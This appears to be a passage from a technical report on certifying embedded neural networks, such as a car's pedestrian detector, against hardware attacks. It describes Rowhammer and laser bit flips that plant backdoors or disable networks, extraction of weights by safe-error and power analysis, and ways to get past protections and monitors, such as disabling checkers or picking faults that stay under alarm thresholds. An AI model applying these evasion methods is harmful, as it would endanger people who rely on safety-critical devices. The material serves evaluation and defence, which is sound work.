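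They used the maps to plant a backdoor in a running network, so that a certain patch in a picture makes the network give a chosen answer. Researchers designing earlier attacks of this kind first chose the ideal bits to flip, then looked for memory that could flip them. But hammering a page also flips its other weak bits, which can undermine the attack. Li, Meng and colleagues had designed a backdoor that needs just one flip (*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*). When Roy and colleagues tried it on ResNet-20, it worked well on the SK Hynix module. On the Samsung module, the unwanted flips cut accuracy on ordinary pictures to 64.2%, and the patch produced the chosen answer only 66.7% of the time.

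Roy and colleagues instead accounted for every bit flip that would occur in a page, and placed the weights on the pages where the combined effect best served their attack. They tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16, each with 8-bit and with floating-point weights. On all three modules, the patch produced the chosen answer about 90% of the time or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% before the attack.

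The 90% figure somewhat overstates the effect of the bit flips, because the patch often works without them. It covers about a tenth of the picture, and on an undamaged ResNet-20 it already produced the chosen answer 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with floating-point weights. On the Micron module, the flips raised those rates to 95% and 90%, which is still a large increase. The flips exist only in DRAM, so an investigator who later restarts the device and checks the freshly loaded weights will find nothing wrong.

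A laboratory can't assess the next unit off the production line using a list of dangerous bits from one sample, or using the failure of an attack designed for another chip. But an attack adapted to each module did about equally well on all three, even though the number of vulnerable pages differed more than eightfold between modules. One sample can therefore indicate what an attacker could achieve on other units, provided the laboratory adapts the attack to that sample and the other units aren't much more or less vulnerable. All three modules had at least 18,000 vulnerable pages, and none was as resistant as the memory that protected ResNet-20 in the *DeepHammer* experiment.

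### What to assume about the memory

A laboratory could test many samples. This is the only approach that measures the actual product, and it may show that a provider has chosen unusually good memory. But if three units show no dangerous flips, as many as 63% of the product line could still have them (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Getting that figure below 5% would require 59 clean units. Mapping one module takes 80 hours at the speed of the *DeepHammer* experiment. *GPUThor* reports spending a day on each bank, and by that paper's figures an A6000 has 384 banks, so mapping a single card would take more than a year.

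The laboratory would also have to repeat the work with different stored data, because *DRAM-Profiler* (2024) found that the data affects which cells flip. It would have to test disturbances besides Rowhammer too, such as RowPress, which keeps a row open for a long time instead of opening it repeatedly. RowPress damaged eleven networks much faster than Rowhammer did on the Samsung chip used in *Compromising the Intelligence of Modern DNNs* (2024).

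Assuming that any bit can flip, and searching for the worst flips in simulation, takes far less work. The result applies to every unit, and it stays valid if the manufacturer changes its memory supplier or somebody publishes a better access pattern. For single bits, the assumption is realistic on memory like the *DeepHammer* module, where an attacker who controls where the weights go can flip almost any one bit they like. A page has 32,768 bit positions, so with 600,000 flippable bits, each position is vulnerable in about 18 pages on average. Roughly half of these should flip in the direction the attacker needs, judging by *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025), which counted 11,660 cells that flip from 0 to 1 and 11,258 that flip from 1 to 0. A provider therefore can't dismiss a single-bit attack on such memory by objecting that no real chip has weak cells in all the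 right places.

The objection is stronger when an attack needs several chosen bits in the same page. If the weak cells in that module were spread evenly, the chance that any of its million or so pages would be vulnerable at two particular positions would be only about one in 3,000. The evaluator could therefore allow the attacker one freely chosen bit per page. The pedestrian detector's 16,384 bytes of weights fill exactly four pages, so its budget would be four bits instead of three. One bit per page would still be too few on a very weak chip, because an attacker can also exploit flips they didn't choose. On the Samsung module, Roy and colleagues used an average of 20 flips per page against the 8-bit VGG-16. The budget also has to cover the pages that hold the program, since Chen and colleagues needed very few flips there.

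A provider would usually prefer to rely on the memory's own protections. They cover every unit and all the data in memory, and an evaluator can check in minutes that they are switched on. But their record is poor: Nvidia's advice on error correction held up for about thirteen months, and target row refresh didn't stop the attacks on DDR4. Newer memory can count how often a program opens each row. GPUThor predicts that this will be effective but doesn't test it. An evaluator also can't judge a protection whose design the chipmaker keeps secret.

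For the carmaker's new computer, the any-bit assumption is the best basis for the main test, and measurements on a few samples of each memory part should set the budget per page. The protections can then count towards the effort an attack takes, but somebody has to check them again by a set date. The certificate should name the memory's maker and part number, because manufacturers may change the memory during production. The laboratory would then have to measure the new part, but would need to repeat the search on the network only if the budget had grown.

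## Testing whether the model can be copied and whether secrecy protects it

Most of the fault searches described so far need the network's weights, so a provider may argue that the product is safe because nobody outside the company has them. That argument doesn't affect a claim like the pedestrian detector's, which already assumes that the attacker knows the model fully. But if a robustness claim relies on secrecy, the laboratory has to test the secrecy too. An attacker with a copy of the model can try millions of inputs or bit-flips on their own computer, without damaging a chip or setting off an alarm, and then use only the most harmful one on the real product.

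### Reading a stored bit by comparing outputs

A bit-set fault changes a stored 0 but not a stored 1, so its effect can reveal the bit. If setting one bit of a weight changes the network's scores for a given picture, the attacker learns that the bit was 0. This is called a safe-error attack and comes from cryptography. *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* describes one on the AES cipher.

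If a neural network's scores don't change when a fault sets a bit to 1, the bit may already have been 1, or it may have been 0 and the later layers absorbed the error. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) reports simulated attacks on two 8-bit networks, a digit classifier with 109,184 weights and a colour-picture classifier with 89,440. On the digit classifier, a picture revealed 131 bits on average when one class got the maximum score and all the others got zero, and 8,438 when the score was divided between classes. Attackers don't need real pictures, because random noise produced divided scores 90% of the time on the digit classifier. Noise hardly ever worked on the other network, so the researchers generated suitable inputs automatically, using only the scores.

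They could also resolve many of the ambiguous bits. If setting a low bit of a weight changes the scores but setting a higher one doesn't, the higher bit was probably already 1, since changing it would have moved the weight further. With a few hundred inputs, fewer than 1% of these guesses were wrong. At best, the attack recovered about 90% of the top bits. For the picture classifier, this took about 1,500 inputs, while 150 recovered 80%.

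Hector and colleagues then tried the attack with a laser on a microcontroller, using the small digit classifier from the earlier bench experiment. They again recovered 90% of the top bits, with only 15 inputs. The attack needs one inference for each input and each bit, so the time was

15 inputs × 4,960 bits × 0.15 seconds ≈ 3 hours

The researchers knew the model, and the code contained a signal for timing the laser. The trial therefore shows that the faults work, but it does not show that an outsider could copy the network in three hours.

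For the pedestrian detector, testing only the top bits with 150 inputs at 20 pictures a second would take about 34 hours. An attacker with a laser bench could do this, but only if they can see the scores. The controller may output only a braking command, which would reveal far less, so an evaluator should check whether the scores are accessible some other way, such as through a diagnostic port. The simulation should also round the scores as the chip does, because full-precision scores would show tiny changes that rounding removes on the real device.

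### Reading weights from DRAM

In *DeepSteal* (2021), Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues used Rowhammer to read a network's weights. Whether a weak memory cell flips depends partly on the bits stored directly above and below it. The attacker keeps their own data in the weak cell and arranges for the victim's weights to sit in a neighbouring row. After hammering, a flip in the attacker's data reveals the neighbouring bit. The weights stay intact, so checking them would not reveal the attack. The attacker also doesn't need to see the network's outputs.

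On a desktop computer with DDR3 memory, this attack recovered more than 90% of the top bits of ResNet-18's 11 million weights in about ten days. A small network has far fewer bits to read, but the attacker would still need to run software on the device, and the weights would have to be in DRAM.

In both studies, the researchers used the recovered bits to train a copy. They assumed that the attacker had about 8% of the original training data, and they kept each partly recovered weight within the range its known bits allowed. When Hector and colleagues instead filled in the picture classifier's missing bits at random, the copy was right only 26% of the time, compared with 75% after training.

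### Measuring the quality of a copy

A copy can be good for one purpose and poor for another. Both studies report the copy's accuracy, its agreement with the original (how often the two give the same answer, right or wrong), and how well attacks transfer from the copy to the original. To measure transfer, the researchers used the copy to design misleading inputs, fed them to the original and recorded the original's remaining accuracy. Low remaining accuracy means the copy is useful to an attacker.

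| Copy | Original's normal accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement | Original's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 90% of top bits | 94.9% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Colour pictures, 90% of top bits | 79.4% | 75.3% | 85.6% | 1.8% |
| Colour pictures, 60% of top bits | 79.4% | 40.6% | 44.7% | 34.8% |
| ResNet-18, structure only | 93.2% | 72.7% | 73.6% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18, 90% of top bits | 93.2% | 88.7% | 90.6% | 2.2% |
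| Traffic signs, structure only | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 68.3% |
| Traffic signs, with stolen bits | 99.1% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 43.5% |

Agreement with the original model is, on its own, a poor measure of how dangerous a copy is. In the traffic-sign results, a copy trained without any stolen bits already agreed with the original on 98% of the pictures. The stolen bits raised this by less than a percentage point, but they made the misleading inputs much more effective. The colour-picture copy with 60% of the top bits agreed with the original less than half the time, yet inputs designed on it still reduced the original's accuracy from 79% to 35%.

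A protocol also needs a baseline copy, trained on the same data but without the stolen bits. Rakin and colleagues included one. Hector and colleagues didn't, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from the stolen bits.

These transfer tests used misleading inputs. For hardware faults, a laboratory would also need to run its fault search on the copy and inject the selected faults into the original. It could then compare the damage with that from two other sets of the same number of faults, one chosen at random and one chosen using the real weights. If the faults chosen using the copy do nearly as much damage as those chosen using the real weights, secrecy gives little protection against this attack, even if the copy is inaccurate.

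### Reading weights from power use and emissions

An attacker can also try to recover weights without causing any faults. A chip's power use depends slightly on how many bits are 1 in the numbers it handles. Suppose the attacker knows that an input is 10 and guesses that the weight is 5. The product would be 50, which has three 1s in binary. A guess of 6 would give 60, which has four. One recording of the power use, called a trace, is usually too noisy to show which guess is right. But over many traces with different inputs, predictions from the correct guess should match the measurements best. The attacker then moves on to the next weight.

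On a microcontroller, this can work with few traces. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a floating-point weight with 99% success from 171 traces, after first recording 50,000 traces with known weights to learn how the chip leaks. However, they recovered only one of the 67 weights in a tiny network, and it was the easiest one because they chose the input that the chip multiplied by it. They also learned and attacked on the same board, whereas a real attacker would have to learn on a different one.

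Larger chips also leak model parameters. *BarraCUDA* (2023, published at a security conference in 2025) recovered weights and biases from the electromagnetic emissions of a graphics processor for small devices. *Kraken* (2026) extended the method to Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the computation in newer graphics processors.

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) argue that neither *BarraCUDA* nor *Kraken* showed that an attacker could steal a model. *BarraCUDA* attacked an untrained network with random weights, and *Kraken* assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier weights. Qaiss and colleagues instead tried to recover whole trained networks in simulation, at first with perfect measurements. They needed fewer than ten traces to recover an AES key. For a network with eight layers, 5,000 traces were enough to make a copy as accurate as the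 original, but even 150,000 didn't recover every weight exactly. Matching the accuracy of VGG-11, which has 11 layers, took 20,000 traces, and 200,000 weren't enough to match that of ResNet-18.

Part of the difficulty is that the networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which round heavily. When the chip adds a small product to a large running total, two weights with neighbouring values often give the same result. The data also become less varied in deeper layers, which leaves the attacker less to compare. With noise at about the level of the *BarraCUDA* measurements, an attack using 12 million traces exactly recovered only 34% of a trained network's first-layer weights and 2% of its second-layer weights.

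A provider can't assume that this reassuring result holds for a microcontroller. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, compared with about 35,000 in the range that Qaiss and colleagues searched, and adding integers causes no rounding. They left integer networks to future work and accepted that these may be easier to attack. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes this kind of attack as especially effective against quantised networks, because there are fewer values to try.

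### What a leakage test can show

Laboratories that certify cryptographic chips don't always try to recover the key. ISO/IEC 17825, a standard for testing such chips against side-channel attacks, relies largely on a statistical test for leakage. In its common form, the tester records many runs with one fixed input and many with random inputs, then compares the two groups at every point in the recording:

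t = (m₁ - m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average power at that point, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of traces. If t is above 4.5 or below -4.5, the tester treats the difference as a leak, because chance alone would produce one that large only about seven times in a million. But a trace has many points, and with the 24,400 that Fillo and colleagues recorded, a chip that didn't leak could still have about a 15% chance of crossing the threshold somewhere. Testers therefore usually repeat the measurement and count only the points that cross the threshold both times.

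Nearly every unprotected network would fail this test if the laboratory varied the input picture, because the chip handles different numbers for different pictures. To find out whether the weights leak, the laboratory should keep the picture the same and compare traces for one fixed value of a weight with traces for random values. The provider would have to supply a version of the program that lets the laboratory change that weight.

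A leak at that point doesn't mean an attacker can steal the model. In the noise-free simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, every weight leaked as clearly as the leakage model allowed, yet they couldn't copy ResNet-18. The t-test doesn't measure how many traces an attacker needs to identify a weight, or whether they can reach the deeper layers.

A pass does not prove that the weights are safe either. Suppose a weight changes the average power by 0.1 units and the standard deviation is 5. With 10,000 traces in each group, t is about 1.4 and the chip passes. With 200,000 in each group, t is about 6.3 and the same chip fails. At 20 pictures a second, an attacker could record 200,000 traces in under three hours. The t-test also examines each point separately, so it can miss a leak that appears only when an attacker combines several points, as in the higher-order attacks that *Kraken* introduced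 for neural networks.

Leakage testing is still an easy way to find where to look. The laboratory should then try to recover weights from those places with a stated number of traces, and report how far it got in each layer. Partial recovery also matters, because Qaiss and colleagues kept the first layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, which took less data than training a copy from scratch and made misleading inputs transfer better to the original model.

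### Attacks that don't need the weights

Keeping a model's weights, gradients and test data secret wouldn't stop every attack. CoarseHammer, an attack designed by Abumandour and colleagues, requires knowing only the network's structure. That is enough to locate the fragile high-precision values, such as the biases, and the attacker doesn't need to choose individual bits within them. In simulations where every attempted bit flip succeeded, the attack reduced six image and speech networks to guessing in at least 90% of runs, using no more than 32 flips. It did the same to four language models in at least 81% of runs, using up to 64 flips.

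CoarseHammer also works on memory with very few weak cells. When only one bit in 100 million could be flipped, it reduced the accuracy of the image and speech networks to chance in up to 84% of runs. The Bit-Flip Attack and *DeepHammer* never did this, although both had all the weights. An attack that had 90% of the weight bits also failed, so even a nearly complete copy of the model may not help an attacker who has little choice of which bits to flip.

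The researchers then attacked a real server with DDR4 memory and its usual Rowhammer protection. After they had mapped the memory, each attack took about half a minute. For nine of the ten models, median accuracy fell to within 0.3 percentage points of random guessing, and ResNet-50's fell from 96.1% to 13.4%. Frequently changing the weights gave only limited protection. In a simulation with up to four flips per pass through the training data, four of the six image and speech networks always ended up no more accurate than random guessing, even though training continued.

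Keeping the weights secret still protects against more controlled attacks. CoarseHammer makes a network useless but doesn't let the attacker choose its answers, and a monitor might notice the failure. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, or to make the network miss only certain pedestrians, has much more use for the weights. Keeping the network's structure secret might help too, but many products use published designs, and Abumandour and colleagues cite several ways to recover an unknown design.

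The attack was demonstrated only on values in DRAM, so the result doesn't directly apply to a microcontroller, but a microcontroller's biases may be just as exposed to a laser. Suppose the pedestrian detector's 32-bit bias for the answer "clear" is a small positive number. Setting its second-highest bit adds about a billion to the total, so the network will answer "clear" to almost every picture. The attacker needs to know where the program stores that bias, but doesn't need to know any of the weights. They might work out the location from a public inference library or by trial and error on a used controller.

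A laboratory can test whether secrecy protects the model by giving one team the full model and another only its structure and memory layout, then letting both choose faults within the same budget. If the second team can also stop the car from braking, the provider can't claim that keeping the weights secret prevents that attack.

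## Testing protections against an attacker who knows them

A provider who can't count on secrecy can add a protection that tolerates or detects faults. Researchers have published many such protections, and most work well against the attack they were designed to stop. An evaluator has to assume that the attacker has studied the protection and will change the attack to get around it.

### Hardening, checking and repeating

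Some protections make individual bits matter less. In binarisation, the developer trains a network whose weights are all +1 or -1, multiplied by a common scale, so no flip does much more damage than another. Abumandour and colleagues cite a test on ResNet-20 in which binarisation raised the mean number of flips the Bit-Flip Attack needed from 28 to 541. Binarisation also requires retraining the network and lowers accuracy, by about two to four percentage points according to *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025).

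*Aegis* (2023) keeps the original weights and adds small classifiers to the hidden layers. The device picks one of these classifiers at random for each picture, so a fault in a late layer does not affect answers from earlier layers. One published attack needed 35 times as many bit flips to reach a similar success rate against this defence. Binarisation and *Aegis* both assume that the attacker changes weights, not code.

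Checksums reveal altered weights. The developer computes a short signature for each group of weights, and the device recomputes the signatures while it runs. A mismatch shows which group has changed. RADAR, one of the schemes that Yan and colleagues summarise, stores two bits per group. With groups of 64 weights, the pedestrian detector's signatures would take up only 64 bytes.

A simple signature, such as the sum of the weights, can miss a deliberate change. Flipping the top bit of a weight of 5 lowers the sum by 128, and flipping the top bit of a weight of -20 raises it by 128, so an attacker who does both leaves the sum unchanged. A cryptographic code with a secret key detects such changes but takes longer to compute. Even a perfect code can't detect a transient laser fault injected when the device reads the Flash again after the check.

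The device can also run each inference twice and compare the answers. This doubles the computing time and catches a transient fault that hits only one of the runs. A lasting fault gives the same wrong answer twice, unless the second run uses a separate copy of the weights. An attacker can also cause the same transient fault in both runs. In one of the electromagnetic tests by Hommes and colleagues, 13% of attempts succeeded. If the two runs were independent, an attacker would hit both in about 1.7% of attempts. The attacker would then need 59 attempts on average instead of eight, and would set off about 13 alarms before succeeding. Repetition adds very little protection against a laser that succeeds nearly every time.

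DeepDyve, another scheme Yan and colleagues summarize, checks the answer with a much smaller network, which adds about 9% to the computation. Köylü (2023), in *Countermeasures against Fault Injection Attacks in Neural Networks and Processors*, saves time by repeating only selected parts of the computation.

### Monitoring the network as it runs

*Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues, 2021) describes two simple monitors. One runs a stored reference picture through the network from time to time and compares every output with the expected value. The other measures the share of neurons in each layer with an output above zero, and warns if that share is unusually high or low, for example more than three standard deviations from its mean.

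Both monitors typically detected more than 96% of faults in large classifiers with 1,000 outputs. The reference picture may detect a much smaller share of faults in a small 8-bit network, where rounding hides many of them. In the digit classifier of Hector and colleagues, even the more revealing pictures were sensitive to only about 1% of the bits. A provider would need a set of reference pictures that together are sensitive to all the dangerous bits.

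*BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a protection for compiled programs. It calculates how the last layer would have to change to turn each answer back into a random guess. The developer measures the normal range for the size of this change on the training data, and a value outside that range triggers an alarm. The method doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the bits.

BitShield also protects its own code. The compiler scrambles some of the monitor's numbers using the checksum of the correct program, and the device unscrambles them using the checksum of the program in memory. If a fault has changed the code, the numbers come out wrong and the monitor's result should fall outside the normal range. BitShield also compares checksums directly before every layer and deliberately crashes the program if the code has changed.

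*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) adds a hardware monitor to an AI accelerator. Counters record statistics for each layer, such as the share of zeros, and a tiny neural network on the same chip checks them for patterns that look like an attack. The counters and the network would add less than 4% to the chip's area and less than 3% to its energy use.

However, the detection rates and the overheads come from different designs. Rahaman and colleagues measured detection with three larger detectors combined, running on a graphics processor. They estimated the overheads from a chip design for the tiny network, and nobody has built that chip. The loss was also among the most informative measurements, but calculating it normally requires the correct answer, which a device in use doesn't have. An evaluator would have to check which measurements the finished chip uses and test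 detection again.

### Protecting the memory and the chip

The number of extra bits in an error-correcting code grows with the number of errors to correct, as Rahaman and colleagues explain:

extra bits per word ≈ t × log₂(n)

Here t is the number of wrong bits the code can repair, and n is the length of the word including the extra bits. For 64 bits of data, repairing each additional error takes about 7 extra bits, so repairing three takes about 21, which increases memory by a third. Rahaman and colleagues consider the overhead of strong codes too high for networks with tens of millions of weights. The pedestrian detector would need only about 5 kilobytes more. A three-error code would repair all three bit-sets in the detector's fault budget wherever they fell, provided the attacker can't disturb the decoder. With the common single-error codes, software might have to handle the remaining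 errors, which takes time.

Other methods separate the attacker's memory from the victim's. Abumandour and colleagues mention ZebRAM, which puts unused rows between rows of data and can use up to 50% more memory, and Citadel, which uses 7.2% more on average. Both would stop one program from using Rowhammer against another, but neither would protect against a laser.

ObfusBFA instead moves the dangerous bits to addresses the attacker can't predict. It inserts a random number of neurons and instructions that have no effect on the result, at random places. The device can create a new layout every ten minutes. Changing the layout that often works for weights in DRAM but hardly for weights in Flash. Microcontroller Flash that survives 10,000 rewrites, a common rating, would wear out in about ten weeks.

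Sensors on the chip react to the disturbance, whether or not it flips a bit. Köylü builds one from ring oscillators, loops of logic gates whose speed varies with the supply voltage. Such a sensor doesn't slow the network down, but the chipmaker has to build it in. Like other sensors, it can miss a disturbance elsewhere on the chip or one made while the power is off.

The table compares the three newest proposals. All the results come from simulation.

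| | BitShield | ObfusBFA | BARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed faults | Rowhammer flips in weights and code | Rowhammer flips in weights and code | Flips in weights |
| Extra computing time | 2.5% on average, up to 8.2% | Up to 5% to protect code, 6.6% to protect weights | About 10%, or 6% with fewer counters |
| Against an attacker who knows the protection | 97.5% of attacks failed | Accuracy fell by up to 9 points | At least 93.8% of attacks detected |
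| False alarms | None on ordinary test pictures | Gives no alarms | About 3% to 4% |

### Designing the adaptive test

The figures in the third row depend on how hard the inventors tried to defeat their own work. In a certification test, a separate team should try, with full access to the protection's design, code and thresholds. Its task is an extension of the earlier search problem:

maximise harm(W', C') subject to no alarm and HD(W, W') + HD(C, C') ≤ S

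W is the network's original bits, and C is the protection's original bits, including its code, thresholds and stored signatures. W' and C' are the same bits after the attack. Faults in the protection count towards the same budget S, so an attacker with three bit-sets who uses one to disable the checker has two left for the weights. If the protection gives a numerical score, the team can subtract it from the loss so that the search looks for faults that do harm without raising the score.

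The team should at least try to:

- choose harmful faults that keep the monitor's measurements in the normal range
- disable the comparison, change a threshold or block the alarm signal
- attack numbers or code that the protection doesn't cover
- cause the fault after the check but before the device uses the value
- set off the alarm deliberately

A detection rate is a poor summary of such a test. If a monitor detects 94% of attacks, an attacker with a copy of the network and the monitor can try attacks offline and use one of the 6% it misses. Rahaman and colleagues suggest calibrating the thresholds separately on each device and checking at random moments, which would make such an attack harder to prepare. The laboratory could test whether it does by preparing the attack on one sample and carrying it out on another.

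### Protections that failed

Like the targeted attack in *T-BFA*, other attacks that force chosen answers have defeated binarised weights. Yan and colleagues list results for two kinds of binarised network. An attack that plants a backdoor succeeded 94.8% of the time against one kind and 74.5% against the other. An attack that changes the answer for a single chosen picture succeeded every time against both.

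Range restriction limits each layer's outputs to the range seen in training. Abumandour and colleagues added it to six 8-bit networks and repeated their attack on the biases, and the success rate didn't change for any network. In 91% of the layers, the limits were the same as those the 8-bit format already imposed. A faulty bias holds a neuron's output at the limit, which range restriction allows.

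*Aegis* also offered little protection in their tests. It had forced the Bit-Flip Attack to use up to 38 times as many flips, but against the attack on the biases it raised the median number of flips only from four to six. Most of the targeted values were in the earliest layers, so nearly all the exits failed together. Even when the researchers trained the exits against this attack, accuracy still fell to chance in 99% of runs, after a median of ten flips.

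Many checksum schemes leave the same values unprotected. According to Abumandour and colleagues, RADAR concentrates on the top bits of 8-bit weights, and HASHTAG checks the layers that a gradient search would choose. Both were reasonable choices against the attacks known at the time. The researchers argue that their attack would also defeat ObfusBFA because the attack doesn't need exact addresses, but they didn't test this.

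A checker can fail even if its mathematics is sound. In their earlier work on compiled programs, Chen and colleagues pointed out that the checks become part of the program, so they can be attacked too. The BitShield paper gives an example in which one flipped bit turns an ordinary instruction into an early return from a function, so any checksum comparison later in that function would never run.

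No attack on code succeeded against BitShield in 5,000 trials, but in 2,346 of them the simulated attacker found no usable bit, partly because the simulation gave it only 256 megabytes of memory to search. The attacker built its larger attacks from bits that each escaped detection when flipped alone. It never looked for flips that cancel each other out in the checksum, although BitShield's checksum, Adler-32, is meant for accidental errors and doesn't rule out such flips.

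Attacks on weights succeeded in 187 of 2,500 trials (7.5%), where success meant lowering the network's accuracy by at least three percentage points without triggering an alarm. For one network, the success rate was almost 25%. The average success rate rose to 15% when the attacker avoided up to 90% of the bits that most affect the monitor.

The adaptive test of ObfusBFA was much weaker. The attacker flipped more bits around each original target, which Yan and colleagues call the only viable option. They report no significant drop in accuracy, but in the worst case it fell from about 85% to 76% on two of their five networks. In the tests on code, accuracy held while crashes and timeouts increased. A safety evaluator would count those crashes and timeouts as failures until someone shows that the device can stop safely.

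BARE-AI's argument that an attacker can't cause faults in the monitor covers only Rowhammer. A laser could still change bits in the on-chip memory where the monitor keeps its data. Rahaman and colleagues propose running three copies of the monitor with a majority vote, which would add little overhead because the monitor is so small, but they haven't tested this design against physical faults.

### When a gain is too small to count

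The training seed alone can change the number of flips needed by a factor of three, so a protected network that needs twice as many flips as one unprotected network is weak evidence that the protection works. Even if the protection had no effect, the protected network would need more flips than the unprotected one half the time.

When an evaluation compares three protected networks with three unprotected ones, the chance that every protected network beats every unprotected one by luck is 1 in 20. With five of each, it is 1 in 252. A laboratory that can't train that many should treat a small gain as no gain. The increase from four flips to six with *Aegis* would be well within the usual variation.

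Published figures for the same protection can also differ. NeuroPots lures attackers to decoy weights and checks those weights. The BitShield paper reports that it adds 3.9% extra time and has a 100% success rate, while the ObfusBFA paper reports 9.7% and 93.3%. The provider therefore has to measure the extra time and the success rate on the actual product.

### Simulated and real faults

Dumont and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested any defence specific to neural networks against real fault injection. The work on BitShield, ObfusBFA and BARE-AI doesn't include such a test either. Chen and colleagues based their simulation on measurements of 40 memory modules, which makes the number of weak cells realistic, but they assumed that every planned flip succeeds. Abumandour and colleagues attacked a real server without the added defences, and tested range restriction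 and *Aegis* only in simulation.

Real attacks have defeated general hardware protections, including the error correction tested in *GPUThor* and the RP2350's defences against fault injection. Neither experiment involved a protected neural network, but they are a good reason not to accept simulation alone as evidence that a protection works.

A bench test can reveal problems that a simulation of flipped weights leaves out. A glitch might make the processor skip the instruction that compares a signature, or the same pulse might corrupt both the weights and the checker. The laboratory should run the same attack with the protection off and then on, at the same equipment settings. Without the unprotected run, it can't tell whether the protection worked or the attack missed.

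### False alarms

A monitor that checks every picture has many chances to raise a false alarm. If BARE-AI's false alarm rate of 3% to 4% applied to each of the pedestrian detector's 20 pictures a second, the car would get a false alarm at least every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay the response, so an attack could affect a few pictures before the car responded.

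BitShield caused no false alarms on ordinary test pictures at its default setting. But even 10,000 pictures, the full size of the test sets, would amount to little more than eight minutes of driving. Without a false alarm in that time, the true rate could still be one every three minutes. To show a rate below one in 1,000 hours, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours of recordings without a false alarm.

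Those recordings must include unusual conditions. When Chen and colleagues gave one of their networks pictures from other collections, BitShield raised false alarms on 1.3% of them. A car's camera may produce equally unfamiliar pictures in the first snow of winter. Widening the normal range removed these alarms, but at the widest setting, attacks on the weights of another network succeeded eight percentage points more often. The laboratory therefore has to measure both false alarms and detection at the setting the product will use.

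### Time to detect and react

An alarm is only useful if it comes early enough. In the worst case, a fault occurs just after a check, so the device has to satisfy

time between checks + time to check + time to reach a safe state < time until harm

In the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, the right-hand side is called the fault-tolerant time interval. Suppose the pedestrian detector has one second between a fault and the last moment at which braking still helps. Running a reference picture after every 100 camera pictures adds only 1% to the computation, but leaves up to five seconds between checks, which is too long. Running one after every ten adds 10% and shortens the gap to half a second, so the check and the reaction have to fit in the remaining half second.

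Rahaman and colleagues report that BARE-AI decides in about six clock cycles. That figure excludes the time the counters take to collect their measurements and the time the alarm takes to reach the brakes. A laboratory should measure the time from the fault until the whole system is safe.

Köylü and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could respond by warning the driver that it is switching off. That may work on an empty motorway, but it doesn't work if the driver hasn't been watching the road and a pedestrian is two seconds away.

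### When stopping is the hazard

BitShield crashes the program when it detects altered code. This prevents a wrong answer but makes the device easier to stop. In one unprotected network, flipping any one of 12,070 of the 343,248 code bits could reduce it to guessing. With the checksum comparison in place, flipping almost any code bit can stop the network. Chen and colleagues don't count a crash as a successful attack because their attacker wants to remain unnoticed, but someone who wants to harm a patient may not mind being noticed.

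An infusion pump might have to continue at a fixed rate that a doctor has set in advance, instead of stopping. That rate must not depend on the network, and the software that applies it needs its own protection.

Restarting is a common alternative, but it does not remove a lasting fault in Flash, so the device may restart repeatedly. The attacker can also repeat the attack. If each attack took half a minute, like the one by Abumandour and colleagues, a device that needed a minute to restart could be out of use most of the time.

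Automatic repair avoids the stop but can leave the network in an uncertain state. BARE-AI replaces suspicious weights with the layer's average. In the paper, an attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.1% to 29.3%. One table gives the accuracy after repair as 94.1%, which is higher than before the attack, while another gives 46.9%. Until the provider can explain such a difference, the evaluator should treat the repaired network as new and untested and keep it from controlling anything dangerous.

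The laboratory should deliberately set off every alarm, during normal operation and at the worst possible moment, and then do so repeatedly. The safety engineers can judge the resulting behaviour as they would any other failure. If a pump has no state in which it can safely wait for help, its acceptance criterion has to include a minimum service that continues during an attack.

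## Rating the attack and deciding whether the evidence suffices

Suppose a laboratory finds three bit-sets that prevent the pedestrian detector's car from braking. The detector then fails the acceptance criterion, but the certification body still needs to know who could carry out the attack. A criminal following instructions from the internet might repeat one attack in an afternoon, while another attack might take two specialists half a year. Laboratories that test bank cards and passports use a points system to distinguish such attacks, and it is the obvious candidate for embedded networks too.

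### How chip certification scores an attack

The points system is part of the Common Criteria. The provider first writes a security target, which states what the product protects and under what conditions. Evaluators then look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. This part of the evaluation is called vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) and has five levels, which test the product against increasingly capable attackers.

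The EU's scheme, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria and doesn't let providers certify themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) assigns assurance level "substantial" to certificates at AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2, and "high" to those at levels 3 to 5.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the points for smartcards and similar devices in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made the document's second version binding for new evaluations in late December 2025. In May 2026, ISO/IEC published a new edition of the part of the Common Criteria that defines the AVA_VAN levels, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), but ENISA's tables apply to every edition.

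Evaluators score an attack in two phases and add the points together. Identification is the work of developing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another unit. Evaluators assume that a different attacker does this, using a step-by-step script from the first attacker.

| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour: 0/0; under a day: 1/3; under a week: 2/4; under a month: 3/6; over a month: 5/8; over four months: 6/10 |
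| Expertise | Layman: 0/0; proficient: 2/2; expert: 5/4; experts in several fields: 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0/0; restricted: 2/2; sensitive: 4/3; critical: 6/5; known to only a few individuals: 9/not practical |
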